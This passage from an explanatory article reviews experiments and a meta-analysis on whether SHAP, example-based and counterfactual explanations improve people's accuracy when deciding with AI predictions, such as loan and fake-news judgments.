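| Examples | 79.3% | 49.0% | 65.4% |
| Examples with SHAP | 72.7% | 50.4% | 63.4% |

The first column shows appropriate self-reliance, which was lower with examples than with no explanation. People shown examples were more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and were no more accurate. Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three explanations improved reliance compared with the AI's suggestion alone.

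So examples aren't always safer than feature attributions. The two studies' results may differ because of whether the examples included the true answers, though the tasks and participants also differed. A bank could test this by showing loan officers similar past applicants, with and without saying whether those applicants repaid.

### Highlighted words in news items

SHAP can also explain predictions about text by highlighting the words that contributed most. In *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, 70 people judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake. They answered each item twice, and between answers they saw either no AI advice or a model's prediction, sometimes with SHAP highlighting. Everyone judged five items in each of five conditions, and the model was wrong about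 10 of the 25 items.

AI advice didn't improve overall accuracy. When the model was wrong, people's final answers agreed with it about 61% of the time, whether they saw only the prediction or also saw all the SHAP highlighting at once. Some of them had already given the same wrong answer before they saw any advice, so the model misled people less often than that.

The similar percentages also don't rule out an effect of SHAP. Each condition included 140 answers to wrong advice. Even if we treat these answers as independent, the 95% interval would extend about 11 percentage points on either side of the observed difference.

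Yao tried two changes to the display. In one version, people clicked to reveal the highlighted words three at a time, starting with the largest SHAP values. They switched to wrong advice somewhat less often than people who saw all the highlighting at once. The other version added a warning that the model might fail on satire, ambiguous framing or unfamiliar events. People who saw the warning agreed with wrong advice less often in their final answers, but they may also have followed correct advice less often. The statistical evidence for both differences was limited.

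### What 33 studies show together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. Combining the results of many experiments makes small effects easier to detect. Each study measured correct and incorrect decisions and assigned different people to different kinds of support.

Haag expressed the effects as standardised mean differences. For two groups, this is the difference between their average accuracies divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies from person to person. The results for decisions with both a prediction and an explanation depend heavily on the comparison:

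| Compared with | Participants | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No support | about 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28–0.76) |
| The prediction alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01–0.16) |

If the standard deviation is 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 is a gain of about 8 points and an effect of 0.09 is a gain of about 1.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. According to Haag, *A meta-analysis of the utility of explainable artificial intelligence in human-AI decision-making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found a similarly small gain from explanations across nine articles, but the gain wasn't statistically significant.

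Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear randomisation or from excluding participants after the experiment had started. The gain over the prediction alone was larger in the riskier studies:

| Risk of bias | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

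The difference between the three groups was statistically significant (p = 0.02). Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = 0.06). Weak methods may have exaggerated the benefits, although the riskier studies could also have used different tasks or explanations.

### Why one study can favour counterfactuals

Haag also compared the types of explanation, again relative to the prediction alone:

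| Explanation type | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19) |
| Examples | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21) |

A direct test found no significant difference between feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals (p = 0.49), and their intervals overlap. Only the effect for feature attributions is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean they work better than the other two, whose intervals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm.

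This doesn't contradict the loan experiment, which isn't among the pooled studies. The experiment's estimates for counterfactuals and SHAP were also too close to tell apart. If its baseline was the group without AI, the corresponding pooled effect is 0.52, which includes the benefit of the prediction.

A pooled average can also hide effects that differ between tasks. If counterfactuals raise accuracy by 5 points in one experiment and lower it by 5 in another of the same size, the average effect is zero.

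The displays within a category also differ. Haag's counterfactual category includes Anchors rules, which the loan experiment tested separately. It also includes *An empirical evaluation of predicted outcomes as explanations in human-AI decision-making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), a lending experiment in which participants saw predicted outcomes. According to Haag's summary, participants tended to rely on the AI when they saw those outcomes, especially when the AI was wrong. The later analysis of the loan data suggests the opposite.

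Haag argues that explanations are more useful the better they fit the task. This is plausible, since LIME helped in the furniture experiment, where people had to predict the effect of a small change, but not in the experiment on incomes and professions. But Haag didn't measure fit, so the meta-analysis doesn't test this idea. The meta-analysis also pools overall accuracy, so it can't show whether a type of explanation helps when the model is wrong and does harm when it is right.

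### How much of the evidence is about SHAP

The appendix to the meta-analysis lists SHAP for only three of the 27 articles. The number that used SHAP may be higher, because many entries are labelled only "feature attribution". One of the three is the furniture experiment, which compared having explanations with having no support, so it doesn't contribute to the pooled effect of 0.09.

*OpenHEXAI* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested SHAP and three other attribution methods on predictions about credit and reoffending, and the effect on accuracy varied by method. In *Effect of confidence and explanation on accuracy and trust calibration in AI-assisted decision making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Adding SHAP explanations to the model's prediction didn't improve their accuracy.

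Many of the other pooled studies used images or text, such as photographs of mushrooms, offensive tweets and fake hotel reviews. As with the skin cancer images, these results may not apply to SHAP charts of tabular data, so the pooled effect for feature attributions could overstate or understate the effect of those charts.

Haag also excluded experiments in which the same people worked under several conditions, because what they learn in one condition can affect the next. The rule is sensible for a meta-analysis, but it excludes the experiments with professional fraud reviewers and several with doctors.
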